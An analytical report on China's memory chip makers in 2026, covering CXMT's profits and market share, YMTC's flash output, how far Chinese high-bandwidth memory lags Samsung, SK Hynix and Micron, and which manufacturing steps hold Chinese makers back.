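CXMT lost 5.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. In the same period of 2026, it made a net profit of 131 billion to 132.5 billion yuan, or almost $20 billion, according to preliminary results reported in Business Standard's *China's CXMT swings to profit* (2026). Its gross margin in the third quarter was 89.53%, so it spent about 10.5 cents making chips for every dollar of sales.

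*CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (闫, 2026) quotes Guo Tao, a Chinese AI specialist, who calls the leaders' shift to HBM "only a secondary tailwind" and gives more weight to CXMT's better yields, added capacity and maturing products. This has some merit as an explanation of CXMT's market share. Its third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier, which is faster growth than either DDR or LPDDR achieved worldwide, so it must have sold more memory, or better memory, relative to its competitors.

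It is a much less convincing explanation of CXMT's profit. If CXMT had sold the same chips at a quarter of the price, with the same costs, its gross margin would have been 58% instead of almost 90%, and its revenue would have been only $4.5 billion. The company also has to pay for research and overheads out of its gross profit. Higher yields and fuller factories lowered its costs, as its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors, but lower manufacturing costs could not have raised revenue sevenfold.

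The published margins for CXMT and the Korean companies are not directly comparable. CXMT's appears higher, but some of the figures are gross margins and others are operating margins, which also subtract the costs of research, sales and administration.

| Q3 2026 | Revenue | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division | $110 billion | $80 billion (operating) | 72% |
| SK Hynix | $79 billion | $63 billion (operating) | 80% |
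| CXMT | $17.8 billion | $15.9 billion (gross) | 89.5% |

The Korean figures include flash. Samsung's also include its contract manufacturing of other companies' chips, but memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of the chip division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). The operating profits come from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026) and *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

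Even before research and overheads, CXMT's profit was a quarter of SK Hynix's operating profit and a fifth of the Samsung chip division's. Net profit is a fairer comparison with SK Hynix. CXMT's was about 54 billion yuan ($8 billion) in the third quarter, calculated by subtracting its half-year profit of 77.6 billion yuan from its nine-month figure, while SK hynix (2026) reported 39.8 trillion won (about $30 billion). The shortage has greatly increased CXMT's profits, but its rivals have earned more from it and can also spend that money on factories.

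### Foreign customers

CXMT's boom has been mostly in China, although a shortage is a good time for a new supplier to find customers. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to long-term agreements, Nam reports, and smaller buyers have to compete for the rest. In TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*, Counterpoint attributes CXMT's growth partly to rising domestic demand. CXMT supplies Huawei, and its revenue from servers passed its revenue from phones for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Cao said CXMT had signed long-term agreements with several major customers but did not name them.

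Apple has pushed harder in public than any other foreign computer maker to use Chinese memory. It argues that Chinese chips could ease the shortage for electronics that raise no security concerns. According to CSIS, American lawmakers have hinted that other, unnamed technology companies are exploring the same idea. One proposal would let companies use Chinese memory, but only in products they sell in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose allowing purchases from Chinese suppliers.

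A company that asks for permission to buy from CXMT is still far from placing large orders. CXMT is on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military, which makes it an awkward supplier for an American brand. Buyers also have to test a new memory chip in their own products before they can rely on it, which takes a long time in industries such as carmaking. CXMT still had to win top-tier customers when Counterpoint assessed it in the summer. Large orders from Apple or another major foreign brand would be better evidence of the quality of CXMT's chips than its market share is, since Chinese customers have political reasons to buy from it and few alternatives during a shortage.

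### Flash

China is closer to the leaders in NAND flash than in any kind of DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits, according to Choi, and Samsung shipped only one and a half times as much. Dividing a company's share of revenue by its share of bits gives its average price per bit relative to the world average.

| Maker | Share of bits | Share of revenue | Price per bit (world average = 100) |
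|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 24% | 28% | 117 |
| SK Hynix | 21% | 19% | 90 |
| YMTC | 16% | 13% | 81 |

YMTC earned about 30% less per bit than Samsung. The most profitable flash goes into enterprise solid-state drives for data centres, but YMTC sells mainly to phone and personal computer makers. Flash prices rose about as steeply as DRAM prices, with revenue up around 400% on the year and the number of bits up 14%. The companies that sold the most data-centre drives gained the most from the price rise. Kioxia, the Japanese company that YMTC had overtaken in bits, increased its revenue by 40% in one quarter and took 15% of the market, two percentage points more than YMTC.

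As with CXMT, the first estimates for YMTC proved low. Counterpoint originally put YMTC's second-quarter share at 14% of bits, narrowly ahead of Kioxia, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). By October, Counterpoint had raised its figure for that quarter to 16.5%, according to 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*. YMTC would rank second if Counterpoint counted SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, as a separate company.

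YMTC's share of flash bits shipped rose by nearly four percentage points in a year, from a little over 12%. Because the market grew by 14%, YMTC's shipments must have risen by roughly half. No other large maker of DRAM or flash has both such a high share and such fast growth in volume, as opposed to price.

Flash makers fit more bits on a wafer mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they depend less than DRAM makers on printing finer patterns. YMTC makes the cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together, a technique it calls Xtacking. Each wafer can go through the process that suits it best, and 권 describes the method as a way for YMTC to add layers with the equipment it already has. SK Hynix, for comparison, plans to use its 321-layer process for more than half of its flash capacity in South Korea by the end of the year, according to 杨 (2026),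 in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

Bonding also makes wafer starts a misleading measure of YMTC's capacity. Each finished flash wafer takes two starting wafers, one for the cells and one for the circuits, so counting both would make the company look twice as large as it is. Its share of bits avoids this problem.

YMTC is weakest in data centres. Counterpoint estimates that YMTC earned almost no revenue from servers in 2024, but expects them to provide 39% of its revenue by 2028. To reach that share, YMTC would have to win customers outside China for its enterprise drives, and it faces even tighter American restrictions than CXMT does.

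### Korean plants in China

In all these shares, output from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China counts as Korean. Samsung makes flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian.

Industry estimates from 2022 and 2023 put the Xi'an plant at about 40% of Samsung's flash output, the Wuxi plant at about 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM output, and the Dalian plant at about 20% of SK Hynix's flash output. These shares may have changed since, and Wuxi's has probably fallen, because SK Hynix has been expanding production at M15X, a new plant in South Korea.

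Citrini forecasts that Chinese-owned companies will start 400,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, including 50,000 at YMTC and its subsidiary XMC. That is 19% of the total for the companies it covers. If we count by location instead and the older shares still hold, SK Hynix's Wuxi plant would add up to 236,000 wafers a month and raise China's share to about 30%. If Wuxi now accounts for only 30% of SK Hynix's DRAM, China's share would be 28%.

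In flash, counting the Korean-owned plants in China would add about 14 percentage points to YMTC's 16% of the world's bits. That would bring China's share to about 30%, almost exactly as much as Samsung and SK Hynix make outside China. Ownership is a better guide than location to what China's own industry can supply, because Samsung and SK Hynix decide who gets the memory they make in Xi'an and Wuxi, and they keep the profits.

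## How many generations behind are Chinese makers in high-bandwidth memory?

At the end of 2026, CXMT was one product generation behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It was starting to make HBM3E in limited quantities, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were mass-producing HBM4. CXMT was a little under three years behind judging by product name, but more than four years behind judging by performance in tests. China's other HBM makers were further behind or much smaller.

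### When each company started

The table shows when each company began mass production. The leaders' dates up to 2024 come from their own announcements. The speeds and capacities are the maximum for each generation.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Capacity per stack (GB) | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 8 | By 2017 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
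| HBM3 | 819 | 24 | 2022 | 2023 | Skipped | No confirmed start |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 48 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | November 2026, limited |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 64 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | None |

The table leaves out HBM2E because CXMT skipped it. In *Mapping China's HBM Advances* (spring 2025), Wang suggests that CXMT did so because most Chinese AI chips already carried HBM2E from foreign suppliers, so little of that market would have remained by the time CXMT was ready. Skipping a generation is not necessarily a sign of weakness, since Micron skipped HBM3 and still began making HBM3E in the same year as SK Hynix.

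The usual way to measure the lag is to subtract the first maker's date from CXMT's in the same row. For HBM2, that gives 2024 − 2016, or eight years, the top of Wang's range of six to eight. In spring 2025, CXMT was reportedly planning HBM3 for 2026 and HBM3E for 2027. The same subtraction gives four years for HBM3 (2026 − 2022) and three for HBM3E (2027 − 2024), which are the figures Wang published. A few months later, Chen and Li, in *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*, put the gap at two years because the reported target for HBM3E had moved from 2027 to 2026.

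Most of these estimates are therefore based on plans. Published estimates of the lag fell from about four years to two during 2025, even though CXMT had not mass-produced anything newer than HBM2.

### One generation or four years?

*턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, September 2026) put China one generation behind South Korea in high-bandwidth memory products but three to five years behind in mass-production technology.

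Korean newspapers count HBM3E as the fifth generation of high-bandwidth memory and HBM4 as the sixth, so a company making HBM3E is one generation behind. The time between generations varies, so this count doesn't show the gap in years. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024. If CXMT began in November 2026, it started two years and eight months later.

The label also says little about quality. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that CXMT's HBM3E performed closer in testing to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to its HBM3E, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. SK Hynix has mass-produced HBM3 since June 2022. The lag therefore depends on what one compares:

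| What CXMT has to match | SK Hynix's date | CXMT's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product called HBM3E | March 2024 | November 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
| Production of HBM3E on a larger scale | 2024 | 2027 (planned) | About 3 years |
| The performance of HBM3 | June 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years 5 months |

Measured by performance, CXMT is two generations behind by the Korean companies' count. An HBM3 stack delivers at most 819 GB per second. Zakaria (2025) reports in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that Samsung and SK Hynix have reached 10 gigabits per second per pin with HBM4, which works out at 2,560 GB per second for a stack. If CXMT's HBM3E performs like HBM3, each stack has about a third of the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack.

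Other estimates made in 2026 fall within or near this range. Zafar's *China Closes HBM Gap With Korea To Just Three Years* cites a Korean report from June that put the gap at three years. In July, Wang, by then an analyst at SemiAnalysis, said that CXMT was "roughly four years behind" on HBM, in remarks carried by Webull. The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji put China's HBM3E about two years behind in December, which is a little generous even if the gap is measured by start dates. Four years is the more useful figure for AI chip designers, who have to work with the speed the memory actually reaches. But that figure depends on one anonymous description of test results, and CXMT could improve the product before making it in volume.

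### SK Hynix and Samsung

SK Hynix owes part of its lead to the way it joins the dies in a stack. Samsung and Micron bond them one at a time, using heat, pressure and a thin film. Since HBM2E, SK Hynix has instead heated the whole stack at once and filled the gaps between the dies with a moulding compound. Zakaria explains that this method, called MR-MUF, is faster and carries heat away better. Heat is a serious problem in HBM, and HBM failures are the most common cause of AI chip failures. SK Hynix was also the first to mass-produce HBM3, which Nvidia used in the H100, so it was in a strong position when demand for AI chips surged.

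Samsung began making HBM3E in the same year as SK Hynix but struggled to sell it to Nvidia, the most important customer. Before Nvidia buys a new memory, it tests the stacks with its own processors, a step called qualification. In spring 2025, Wang wrote that both the eight-die and twelve-die versions of Samsung's HBM3E had struggled to qualify for Nvidia's high-end chips over the previous two years. AMD adopted it in the second quarter of 2025, and reports of a deal with Nvidia followed in the third, according to Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market*. By then, Samsung's share of HBM sales had fallen from 40% to 22% in a year.

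Samsung's experience shows that start dates can understate how far behind a maker is. Samsung is level with SK Hynix in HBM3E in the table of generations, but it began supplying Nvidia, the largest buyer, more than a year later. CXMT's customers are less demanding than Nvidia and have fewer alternatives, but they also have to test its memory before they can use it.

Counterpoint Research tracks how HBM revenue has moved between the three leaders since Samsung's low point:

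| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | SK Hynix's lead over Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 49 points |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 33 points |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 35 points |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 37 points |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 17 points |

Samsung gained 12 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and HBM4 has since given it another advantage. It began mass shipments of HBM4 in February and sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, in May, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. SK Hynix had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed its customers' approval. TrendForce said in June that the problem had pushed full mass production back to the third quarter, and that SK Hynix had moved some of its capacity to ordinary DRAM. At the same time, the price of HBM3E,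 the generation SK Hynix had led, was falling, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung's rose 33% in the third quarter, to $8.7 billion, while SK Hynix's rose 11%, to $7.6 billion. Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics, which record the region where goods were made. The two companies package their HBM in different regions, so the regional totals give a rough figure for each.

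Bernstein's estimate is hard to square with Counterpoint's. Its growth rates imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, which is almost level. In Counterpoint's figures for that quarter, SK Hynix earned half as much again as Samsung. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares gives a different winner:

Samsung: 33 × 1.33 ≈ 44

SK Hynix: 50 × 1.11 ≈ 56

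On that basis, SK Hynix would still have earned about a quarter more than Samsung in the third quarter. The export data support the view that Samsung was selling a more valuable product. In September, its HBM exports were worth about four times as much by weight as SK Hynix's, though 권 cautions that this does not mean its prices were four times as high. SK Hynix was also recovering by then, and exports from its regions almost doubled between August and September.

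Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027. Its research director, MS Hwang, says that customers have responded well to Samsung's HBM4 while SK Hynix's growth has slowed, 박 reports. The Swiss bank UBS also puts Samsung first in 2027, with 41% of the bits shipped against 39% for SK Hynix. That two-point lead could easily disappear. Much depends on when Nvidia builds its Rubin chips, which use HBM4, and on how quickly each company can increase its supply.

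### Samples, risk production and mass production

Reports about CXMT differ partly because they use different words for the stages of bringing a chip to market. In sampling, the maker sends customers a small number of units to test with their own processors. In risk production, it runs wafers through the factory before the process is stable or customers have approved the product, and accepts that it may not be able to sell the result. In mass production, it makes the product regularly to fill orders.

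The stages can overlap, since samples may come from a risk production run. There is also no agreed quantity at which mass production begins. An analyst may date it from the first wafers a company starts for paying customers, and a journalist from when finished stacks are arriving in large numbers. The process takes months, so those two dates can fall in different years.

### CXMT's HBM3

In January 2024, SemiAnalysis projected that CXMT could begin shipping HBM3E by mid-2025, which proved more than a year too early. Wang thought CXMT was unlikely to bring HBM3E to market even in 2026, but it may just have managed it.

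CXMT began mass-producing HBM2 in the second half of 2024 and first planned to make HBM3 next, which Wang expected in the first half of 2026. By January 2026 that schedule was in doubt. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described CXMT's HBM as still in early verification, with technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers holding up mass production. In February, however, Jo (2026) reported in *Korea's memory fortress under pressure as China advances* that the official plan was still to mass-produce HBM3 that year.

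Two accounts in June disagreed about CXMT's progress on HBM3. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited a ZDNet Korea report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing. CXMT had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies for samples. An industry source thought mass production in 2026 was unlikely. According to the Korean report that Zafar describes, CXMT was reaching technological parity on HBM3 and was expected to have capacity for 300,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of the year.

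The ZDNet Korea account is more convincing. A factory has to order materials before it can make anything in volume, so missing orders are fairly concrete evidence. The figure of 300,000 wafers is also far too high for HBM. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expected CXMT's total DRAM capacity to be about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with only about 30,000 of those for HBM. The Korean report that gave the 300,000 figure probably confused CXMT's HBM capacity with its total capacity.

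Wang and colleagues, also writing in June, thought CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-die HBM3 and was having even more trouble with the twelve-die version. They estimated that 35% of dies passed testing on the wafer and 70% of stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. They also saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, because its customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

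CXMT's documents gave little sign of an HBM business. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR. The prospectus for its stock market listing set out how it would spend 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and research but did not mention HBM. Ordinary DRAM was also more profitable for CXMT than HBM, so the company had both commercial and technical reasons to move slowly on HBM.

CXMT probably did not mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 in any ordinary sense. If it did not, estimates of Chinese output that assume millions of HBM3 stacks are too high, and the true gap is wider than 70-fold.

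### CXMT's HBM3E

At the end of August, The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. Two chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027 if all went well, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which fits a product that customers had not yet approved.

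Reuters reported on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. It was offering a standard design and an updated one that should improve the yield. Its yield was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and the memory would probably cost more than comparable foreign products. The Reuters report seems to contradict The Information, which reported that production was under way two months earlier. Both can be right if the August wafers were a trial run and the later ones were for sale.

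The Korean press took the October details as evidence that the gap persisted. *중CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026) reported in early November that CXMT was struggling to produce HBM3E while Samsung and SK Hynix were expanding their supply of HBM4. The low yield also raises the cost of each working stack. If starting a stack costs the same in either factory, a working stack costs 2.8 times as much at a 25% yield as at a 70% yield.

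*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. Ten days later, the investment bank Morgan Stanley said that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E in November, with a yield of about 40%. Both statements can be true, because a new wafer takes around four months to become a finished stack, so wafers that CXMT started in November would not become stacks until about March 2027. The opening of CXMT's new HBM packaging plant in Shanghai had also slipped from the middle of 2026 to the end of the year, according to *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026).

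The yield is still in dispute. Two days before Morgan Stanley's report, the Japanese bank Nomura estimated it at about 25% after final testing. The banks may have been estimating yield at different stages. If 40% of dies passed on the wafer and 70% of stacks survived assembly (the share in Wang and colleagues' model for HBM3), the final yield would be 28%, close to Nomura's figure. Morgan Stanley's number could also be too high, or include improvements that Nomura missed.

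Kuai Keji compared CXMT favourably with the Korean companies, citing reports that their HBM3E yields were only 10% to 20% when they started in 2024. Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix publishes these yields, so the comparison is weak. It may also overstate CXMT's progress, because a yield of 25% or even 40% is easier to reach if CXMT accepts stacks that run at about the lower speed of HBM3.

Most likely, several customers were testing CXMT's HBM3E in early December and the company had just started a small commercial run. It had probably delivered very few stacks from that run, if any. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources and bank analysts. An AI chip on sale with CXMT's HBM3E inside would be much better evidence, because outside engineers could open it and measure the memory.

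### Other Chinese makers

JHICC is working on HBM2E, using older manufacturing processes. TrendForce reported in January that JHICC's yields had improved but that it was making only small amounts, mainly for testing and niche uses. Samsung and SK Hynix were already mass-producing HBM2E in 2020, so JHICC is at least six years behind.

XMC, which Epoch AI credits with a tenth of CXMT's HBM output, belongs to the flash maker YMTC. YMTC's main advantage in HBM would be its experience with hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon directly, without solder. According to Jo, the National Academy of Engineering of Korea considers YMTC's version more advanced than those of its Korean rivals. This could help YMTC if future HBM stacks use hybrid bonding, but it would still need good DRAM dies.

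JCET, a Chinese packaging company, also depends on another company for memory because it cannot manufacture its own. At a trade fair in 2026, it presented a way of packaging HBM3E that aims for 960 GB per second per stack, or 7.5 gigabits per second per pin. That is faster than HBM3 and about three quarters of the maximum for HBM3E.

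## Which manufacturing steps hold Chinese makers back?

In 2026, a lack of experience held CXMT back more than a lack of machines. It had the equipment to make every part of an HBM3E stack, but defects ruined most of what it made. The one machine it cannot buy, an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanner, becomes much more important at HBM4E, two product generations later.

In the front end of production, the maker prints and etches DRAM dies on a wafer and runs vertical connections through them. In the back end, it thins the wafer, cuts it into dies and bonds the good ones on top of a base die.

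### Printing the DRAM die

A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to the wires that read it. To make billions of cells on one die, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch that pattern into the layer below. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, can print fine features in fewer steps, as Wccftech's *SK hynix reportedly ramps 1c DRAM to six EUV layers* explains. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines and is not allowed to sell them to China.

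Zakaria says two tiny contacts in each cell are especially hard to make. One connects the transistor to the bitline, the wire that carries data out, and the other connects the transistor to the capacitor. Both have to reach the transistor without touching the buried wire that switches it on. The margin for error shrinks with every node until makers switch to EUV.

A maker without EUV can instead expose the same layer several times through different masks, or use self-aligned quadruple patterning. In quadruple patterning, a DUV machine might first print lines 80 nanometres apart. The maker coats the sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls 40 nanometres apart. Doing the same to the walls produces lines 20 nanometres apart, a quarter of the original spacing.

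All this extra coating and etching takes time and creates more chances for defects. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV cuts the number of process steps at advanced nodes by 20% to 30% and improves yield by 3% to 5%. A maker without EUV therefore needs 25% to 43% more steps, so it has to buy more of its other machines or produce fewer wafers.

That is expensive, but Micron did it for years. The table shows how many layers SK Hynix and Micron print with EUV at each node. The SK Hynix figures come from Wccftech and TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, and the Micron figures come from Zakaria.

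| Node | SK Hynix, EUV layers | Micron, EUV layers | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | 0 | 0 | Most of its 2026 output |
| 1a / 1α | 1 | 0 | Its next node |
| 1b / 1β | 4 | 0 | Not reached |
| 1c / 1γ | 5 or 6 | 1 | Not reached |

The lack of EUV cannot be the main reason for CXMT's trouble with HBM3 and HBM3E. Micron makes the DRAM dies for both HBM3E and HBM4 at 1β, without EUV. Samsung had EUV machines, yet Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that its HBM yields were worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron.

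CXMT calls its equivalent of 1z "G4" and its equivalent of 1a "G5". Wang and colleagues think G4 production has become fairly stable, but suspect its yield is still below the 85% to 90% normal for a mature 1z process. They believe CXMT can make G5 without EUV, as Micron did at that node, though with greater manufacturing and design problems.

CXMT is nominally three nodes behind, but the leaders still make some of their DRAM on older nodes. SK Hynix made only about 13% of its DRAM on 1c, its newest node, in the second quarter of 2026 and was projected to reach 34% in the fourth, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026). Micron has moved faster and expected 1γ to provide most of its DRAM bits by the middle of the year. Its move from 1β to 1γ made products 15% faster and cut their power use by 20%.

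The Korean companies are also buying far more EUV capacity. *SK Hynix to double EUV capacity* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that SK Hynix planned to add about twenty machines by 2027, roughly doubling its fleet. In 2026 the company placed an order partly to secure machines ahead of competitors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record 8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. ASML expects EUV exposures per DRAM die to rise from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030.

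Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use a new type of machine, High-NA EUV, to make DRAM in volume by 2028. Its optics have a numerical aperture of 0.55, compared with 0.33 in current EUV machines. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the aperture, so the new machines can print features about 40% smaller. CXMT's disadvantage from lacking EUV grows with each node.

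### Capacitors and transistor gates

DRAM makers build each capacitor in a deep, narrow hole. At the 1x node, the holes were 40 times as deep as they were wide, and Zakaria reports estimates closer to 60 times for advanced nodes. At that ratio, a hole 20 nanometres wide would be 1,200 nanometres deep. If the hole bends or narrows on the way down, the capacitor may hold too little charge or touch its neighbour.

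Chinese toolmakers sell etching machines for this job. AMEC advertises its Primo nanova for the 1x node and beyond, and Naura has two machines that may also be good enough. Zakaria concludes that etching will not seriously hold CXMT back. This is plausible, but China makes only about 15% of the advanced etching tools it needs and 5% to 10% of the deposition tools, which lay down thin films. CXMT has a large stockpile of foreign tools, according to Patel and colleagues, so it does not yet have to rely on Chinese replacements. AMEC and Naura do not publish enough data for outsiders to judge how well their machines work in mass production.

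Inexperience with high-κ metal gates holds Chinese makers back. A thin layer of insulation separates a transistor's gate from the current it controls. Thinner insulation makes the transistor faster, but below a certain thickness, current leaks through. A high-κ material gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer, which leaks less. DRAM makers use these gates in the circuits around the memory cells. SK Hynix increased speed by 33% and cut power use by 21%, partly by adopting them.

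Makers of logic chips have used such gates for years, but a DRAM maker cannot copy their process because it has to build the gates on the same wafer as the memory cells, which cannot withstand as much heat. Other memory makers solved this problem at around the 1z node. Zakaria cites reports that CXMT was struggling with it in 2025, and that the difficulty was lowering yield and slowing the increase in production. He doubts that this will stop CXMT for long, because the solution depends more on experiments and process adjustments than on a machine CXMT cannot get.

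In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Slow circuits around the memory cells could be part of the reason, as could the base die or a weak power supply inside the stack.

### Connections through the dies

An ordinary DRAM die has electrical connections on only one face. In an HBM stack, data and power also pass through each die to reach the ones above, using thousands of copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The maker etches the holes, lines them and fills them with copper, then grinds away the back of the wafer until the copper is exposed. The maker also adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The top die needs no vias and has bumps on only one side.

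The vias are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. They are much easier to etch than the capacitor holes, which are far narrower. AMEC advertises a machine that can make vias as narrow as 1 micrometre. CXMT began buying equipment for vias and other HBM2 production steps in the third quarter of 2024, according to a Chinese report described by TrendForce (2024).

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to have as much via-making capacity as Micron by the end of 2025. But Wang and colleagues later estimated that CXMT could start 265,000 wafers a month at that time, with only about 5,000 of them going to HBM. Either the earlier forecast was much too high or most of the equipment was idle. Either way, a shortage of via-making machines does not look like the main constraint, because CXMT was using far less HBM capacity than Patel and colleagues had forecast.

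Designing the vias takes more experience than etching them. Power for the top die passes through every die below it, and the voltage falls as it does. Constantly refreshing the DRAM cells also draws a lot of power. For HBM3E, SK Hynix spread power vias all around the die instead of keeping them in two banks. Patel and colleagues report that the die now has almost six times as many vias and that the voltage drop has fallen by up to 75%. They also attribute Micron's rapid progress in HBM to its work on vias and power delivery.

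CXMT has to develop its own layout because other companies keep theirs secret. A poor layout can produce dies that store data correctly but fail at the required speed when they are hot or far up the stack.

### The base die

Until HBM4, memory makers could produce the base die on their own DRAM processes. HBM4 has twice as many data pins as HBM3E, and each pin has to run fast, so Samsung and SK Hynix have moved to processes designed for logic chips. SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, while Samsung has its own logic factories. The most advanced base dies use processes of 5 nanometres or below, but customers can also choose cheaper 12-nanometre ones.

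CXMT has no such process of its own. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, also lacks EUV, and Epoch AI describes SMIC's best process in mass production as 7-nanometre class. That should be enough for a 12-nanometre base die, but not for the best base dies. CXMT could in theory order from TSMC, but experts told Zakaria that TSMC might refuse for political reasons.

Another option is to copy Micron, which used a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die. When Zakaria was writing, Micron's HBM4 reached 9 gigabits per second per pin, compared with 10 or more at the Korean companies. At 9 gigabits, a stack delivers 2,304 GB per second, which is 10% less than at 10 but 84% more than the best HBM3E. A Chinese HBM4 of this kind would be a large improvement on what CXMT had in 2026. The loss of speed may be smaller than 10%, since Micron now advertises about 11 gigabits per second per pin, though Zakaria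 considered an earlier claim of that speed misleading.

Micron has nevertheless chosen TSMC to make its base die for HBM4E. The base die is therefore a moderate handicap for CXMT at HBM4 and a larger one after that. The obstacle here is a missing machine, though SMIC is the company that needs it.

### Bonding the stack

SK Hynix bonds all the dies in a stack with one round of heating, using mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time by thermal compression with a non-conductive film, so a twelve-die stack needs twelve rounds of pressing.

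The underfill, a compound that hardens in the gaps between the dies, conducts heat about twice as well as the film, according to TrendForce (2025). SK Hynix's method also puts less force on the bumps, so the company can add extra bumps that carry no signals but help remove heat. However, the dies can warp because nothing presses them flat while the solder melts. HBM dies are about a twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM dies, according to Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, so they bend easily. SK Hynix dealt with the warping by adding a temporary bonding step.

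Zakaria cites reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method, MR-MUF, from HBM3 onward, while Wang and colleagues say that CXMT's choice is still in dispute. If CXMT uses MR-MUF, it needs a suitable compound. SK Hynix spent years developing its own with the Japanese company NAMICS, which supplies it exclusively. Some Chinese sources name a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, as CXMT's supplier, but Zakaria could not confirm this. Even a good compound takes years to adjust to a particular factory.

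Machines are less of a problem because CXMT can still import most bonding equipment. Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry, and CXMT works with Tongfu Microelectronics, one of the country's largest packaging companies. The Chinese companies Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing tools to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

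A bonding machine may not work in a particular chipmaker's process. For years, SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonders from the South Korean company Hanmi. During a dispute between the two in 2025, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories. SK Hynix had also bought bonders from ASMPT, another established supplier, but Patel and colleagues report that these did not work for its twelve-die HBM3E. SK Hynix therefore had to repair its relationship with Hanmi. Since even the world's most experienced HBM maker cannot easily change suppliers, a newcomer should expect to spend a long time getting its first production line right.

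CXMT built its DRAM business on patents and about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker, and hired engineers who knew how to turn Qimonda's designs into working factories. CXMT could get a good DRAM cell this way, but Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, four years before SK Hynix made the first HBM chip, so CXMT had to learn HBM stacking elsewhere.

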